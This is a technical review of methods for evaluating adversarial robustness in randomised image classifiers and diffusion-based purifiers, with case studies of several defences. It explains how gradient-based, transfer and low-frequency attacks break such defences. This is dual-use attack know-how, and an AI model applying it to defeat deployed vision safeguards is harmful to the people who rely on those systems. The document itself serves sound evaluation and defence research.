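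*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test an attack at the real perturbation budget. The evaluator modifies the network slightly so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within that budget, then runs the attack on the modified network. An attack that misses these planted examples is too weak to trust on the original network. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it. For a randomised defence, the planted example would have to fool the network on most random draws, since otherwise even a good attack might miss it.

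If an attack fails either check, an obvious possible cause is an error in the gradient code, which evaluators can look for by comparing the gradient with finite differences.

### Fixing the random numbers

Evaluators can also give the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence will use. This makes the defence deterministic, so the attack needs only one gradient per step. If the attack succeeds with known random numbers but fails with new ones, the gradient code and the loss are probably sound, and the randomness is causing the failure. If it fails even with known random numbers, averaging gradients over more random draws is unlikely to help.

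Liu and colleagues ran a fixed-noise experiment on two versions of DiffPure, using CIFAR-10. The DDPM version adds noise at the start and during denoising, while the DDIM version adds it only at the start. Under ordinary PGD with 20 steps and ten draws per step, the DDPM version kept 47.27% accuracy and the DDIM version kept 42.19%. When the attacker knew all the noise, accuracy fell to 16.8% and 4.98% respectively, according to the figures that *PurSAMERE* reprints.

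These results do not show that the two purifiers are only 16.8% and 4.98% robust in ordinary use. Let $c(\delta,r)$ be 1 if the defence labels an image correctly with perturbation $\delta$ and random numbers $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_\delta c(\delta,r)\right]\ \le\ \min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_r\left[c(\delta,r)\right]$$

An attacker who knows the defence's random numbers can choose a new perturbation for every draw, while an ordinary attacker must commit to one perturbation before the draw. True accuracy against the informed attacker is therefore a lower bound on true average accuracy against the ordinary one. *PurSAMERE* goes further and says that attacking with known random numbers gives a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy. That would require a perfect attack, because a weak attack can overstate robustness even when the random numbers are known.

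The two scores may differ because the defence benefits from being unpredictable, because the attack on the unpredictable version is too weak, or both. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws per step to lower the DDPM version's score from 47.27% to 41.02%, so the weakness of the original attack explained at least 6 points of the gap. They attribute the rest to the randomness itself, since even an accurate average gradient can be a poor direction for a particular draw.

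### Draws, steps and equal cost

Once the attack works, the evaluator strengthens it with more draws and more steps until accuracy stops falling. Doubling only the draws shows whether the gradient was too noisy, and doubling only the steps shows whether the attack stopped too soon. Doubling both at the end is also useful, because an attack with too few steps may be unable to benefit from a better gradient.

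Liu and colleagues' results for DiffPure show why steps and draws need separating. With 20 steps, going from one draw per step to ten lowered accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%. Going to 200 steps and 20 draws lowered it further, to 48.93%, but this changed both numbers at once. On ImageNet, going from 20 steps and ten draws to 200 steps and 20 draws lowered the accuracy of another diffusion purifier from 46.92% to 35.31%. That test took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards for 1,024 images, which helps explain why evaluators often skip it.

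The first comparison also doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of extra computation, because the stronger attack computed ten times as many gradients. A test with equal computation would give the one-draw attack 200 smaller steps. A fair measure of computation is the number of steps times draws per step times restarts, plus any extra runs of the defence used for scoring.

A level curve shows only that more draws will not help the same attack. The standard attack on the tuned random transformations left accuracy at about 75% however many draws it used, but a different attack cut it to 6%. The evaluator therefore also has to vary the loss, for instance by averaging logits instead of losses. Tramèr and colleagues recommend checking that a higher loss brings the image closer to an error. Restarts help only if this holds, because the attack usually keeps the restart with the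 highest loss. With a randomised defence, it should compare the restarts on new draws, or it may keep one whose loss was highest by chance.

### AutoAttack's version for randomised models

AutoAttack's version for randomised models runs two attacks instead of the standard four, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* explains, and leaves out the gradient-free one. Its two attacks are forms of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. One maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio, which for logits $z$ and true class $y$ is

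$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack merely by being very confident.

The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size when progress has stalled. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

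Noise interferes with these rules. If the measured loss varies mostly by chance, only about half of the steps will appear to raise it, so the program will halve the step size at nearly every checkpoint. In a 100-step attack at 8/255, the step would shrink from 16/255 to about 0.1/255 near the end. This may be harmless because small steps average over draws. Returning to the "best" image is riskier because its high loss may come from lucky draws.

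RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), avoids these problems by accepting only classifiers with a deterministic forward pass. Its creators exclude random classifiers because their answers can change between runs, which requires a different definition of robust accuracy, and because randomness adds variance to gradient estimates, which can make attacks much less effective. RobustBench also excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero and those that run an optimisation loop at prediction time, including some purifiers that use no randomness.

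### Attacks that ignore the defence's gradients

A white-box attacker knows everything a weaker attacker knows, so a good white-box attack should do at least as well as one that only queries the model or one that uses adversarial examples made for another network. If a weaker attack does better, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. Evaluators usually make this comparison with Square Attack, which relies only on queries, and with transfer attacks.

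The opposite result is much less informative, because randomness can defeat Square Attack without making the classifier more robust. A transfer attack may also fail because the other network has different weaknesses.

The evaluator retests the saved images from every attack on new draws of the defence's randomness, then counts an image as broken if any attack still breaks it. Without the retest, each extra attack gives the defence another chance to fail by luck.

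### OPL: a transfer attack beats the white-box attacks

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* presents a defence called Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), a network whose units are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment. The units start in new random positions for every prediction. The network never trains on adversarial examples. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the labels. It labels 86.81% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

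At a budget of 8/255, OPL keeps 76.63% accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack. A separate PGD test used five random draws per step and five restarts. Accuracy was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100, so adding steps had almost stopped lowering it. No matching test varied the number of draws.

Accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* treats this as a good sign, since a gradient-free attack that lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack would be a classic symptom of masked gradients. But the transfer attack does show that symptom. Adversarial images made for an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, about 6 points below the white-box results. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, accuracy was 78.52% under transfer and 82.11% under PGD. The paper acknowledges that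 stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

On these figures, OPL's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most about 70.6%. It could be close to 60% if PGD and the transfer attack broke entirely different images. The results for each image would show how many both attacks broke, without any further attack runs.

The predictive training also seems to help less under the transfer attack. Compared with the same kind of network without it, this training raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 points under transfer. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from gradients that are harder to follow.

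A separately trained OPL network with the randomness switched off would be much easier to test. It scored 76.81%, about the same as the random version, and because it is deterministic, evaluators could run all four standard attacks on it without averaging. They could also try transfer attacks from OPL networks that use four-dimensional vectors instead of two-dimensional ones. Those networks have almost no robust accuracy, so adversarial images are easy to make on them, and they are much more similar to the target than a ResNet-50 is.

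The reported margin of 0.76 points covers five trained networks, but the results also include two runs listed with the same settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Either training sometimes goes badly wrong or the table omits a setting that matters.

### NADD: two attacks that disagree

The purifier in *NADD* adds far more noise than DiffPure, then removes it while steering the result back towards a slightly shifted copy of the input image. It needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, few enough to compute full gradients without a surrogate. The tests used 20 random draws per attack step on a fixed set of 512 images.

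With the WideResNet-28-10 classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 59.52% under 200-step PGD and 71.09% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11% of the test images, similar to its failure on random transformations. Under the ℓ2 limit, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 81.03% compared with 85.30% under PGD. Since neither attack is reliably stronger, the lower accuracy is the one to report.

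*NADD* reports that its purifier beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, where the best comparable adversarially trained network kept 63.38% accuracy. That network kept 66.01% under PGD. Comparing the two defences by their lower scores reverses the ranking, with adversarial training at 63.38% and the purifier at 59.52%.

On ImageNet, the paper's main result of 44.23% at 4/255 comes from AutoAttack alone. The previous best purifier scored 42.15% under the same attack. With 512 images per test, the standard error of that 2-point difference is about 3 points, assuming independent samples. A long PGD attack is the most important missing test, given the gap between PGD and AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

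Evaluators should also check the gradient numerically. With the published settings and a maximum noise level of 80, the usual value for this type of diffusion model, each early denoising step moves the picture at least 85% of the way to the shifted copy, so most of the attacker's influence passes through that copy. Faulty code for guided purifiers left out this kind of path. Full backpropagation includes it as long as the code does not treat the copy as a constant.

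| Check | OPL | NADD |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Nearly level at 100 | Not reported |
| More draws | Not reported | Not reported |
| Different attacks or losses | PGD and AutoAttack within 1 point | PGD and AutoAttack about 12 points apart |
| Restarts | Five | Not reported |
| Large budgets | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient-free attack | Passed | Not reported separately |
| Transfer attack | Failed | Not reported |
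| Known random numbers | Not reported for the random network | Not reported |
| Numerical gradient check | Not reported | Not reported |

The gaps do not mean that either defence is broken. OPL's failed check shows that its white-box score is too high, so the next step is a better attack. The purifier did not fail a check of that kind, but it went through fewer checks.

### Two purifiers tested with partial gradients

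*PurSAMERE* removes the need for averaging by fixing the random seeds and letting the attacker know them. Its purifier searches near the incoming image for one that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. It kept 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of BPDA and 67.9% under 200 steps on a smaller set of images. The small drop suggests that BPDA converged, but it may still have missed adversarial examples, as it missed most of them on the smooth energy-based purifier.

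The comparison with other purifiers is also uneven. *PurSAMERE* lists DiffPure at 42.2% and labels the attack as BPDA, but Li and colleagues obtained that figure with exact gradients, so the new defence was tested with a weaker attack than DiffPure was. Its known seeds make it a good candidate for an exact-gradient test. Such a test would need no averaging, but it would need second derivatives through 232 search steps.

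TARO, a purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, shows how much the gradient can matter. It repeatedly nudges the image towards a target built from copies denoised at different noise levels. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker approximated the gradient with a single purification step, and the basic version of TARO kept 88.27% accuracy. When the attacker differentiated through all the purification steps, accuracy fell to 71.09% on 128 images. The second test also used AutoAttack instead of PGD, so the gradient may not account for the whole drop. PGD with full gradients might lower accuracy further. A version with an extra model of adversarial perturbations scored about 87% in both tests.

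Wesego and Rooshenas also re-attacked CLIPure with second derivatives switched on. Its two versions fell from published accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

### Changes that no pixel limit describes

Most of these tests limit how much the attacker may change each pixel value, or the total distance over all of them. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack on diffusion purifiers that drops both limits. They adapted it from a method for defeating image watermarks. The attack makes low-frequency changes, which are smooth patterns where neighbouring pixels change together. It keeps the result looking like the original by using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity that compares the features a neural network extracts from each image.

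They reason that the purifier's noise drowns out large changes to individual pixels, whereas a subtle change spread across many pixels can survive. This agrees with the simple model of DiffPure, in which broad patterns survive purification much better than fine speckle. Kassis and colleagues report that the attack reduces robust accuracy to around 0%, even when the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies. Under the usual limit of 8/255, DiffPure with majority voting had kept 39.45% robust accuracy. Both results can be correct because the attackers were allowed different kinds of change.

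In 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack against several purifiers, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step. Accuracy was 0.0% for a version of DiffPure, 90.10% for TARO with the extra perturbation model, and 85.41% for an earlier purifier with a similar model. TARO also correctly labelled 94.7% of the images that had caused DiffPure to fail.

The test used only 64 images, repeated three times. If the images were the same each time, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of almost 4 points, more than the reported margin of 1.5. More concerning, TARO's 90.10% accuracy under attack is close to its accuracy without any attack, which was about 92% to 93% in most of the other tests. The attack defeated another purifier completely but barely affected TARO. TARO may be a much better defence, or the attack's gradients may not have worked on its inner search. One way to tell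 is to gradually relax the limit on how far the attacked image may differ from the original. If accuracy does not collapse even when the attack can turn the picture into something else entirely, the attack is not working properly.
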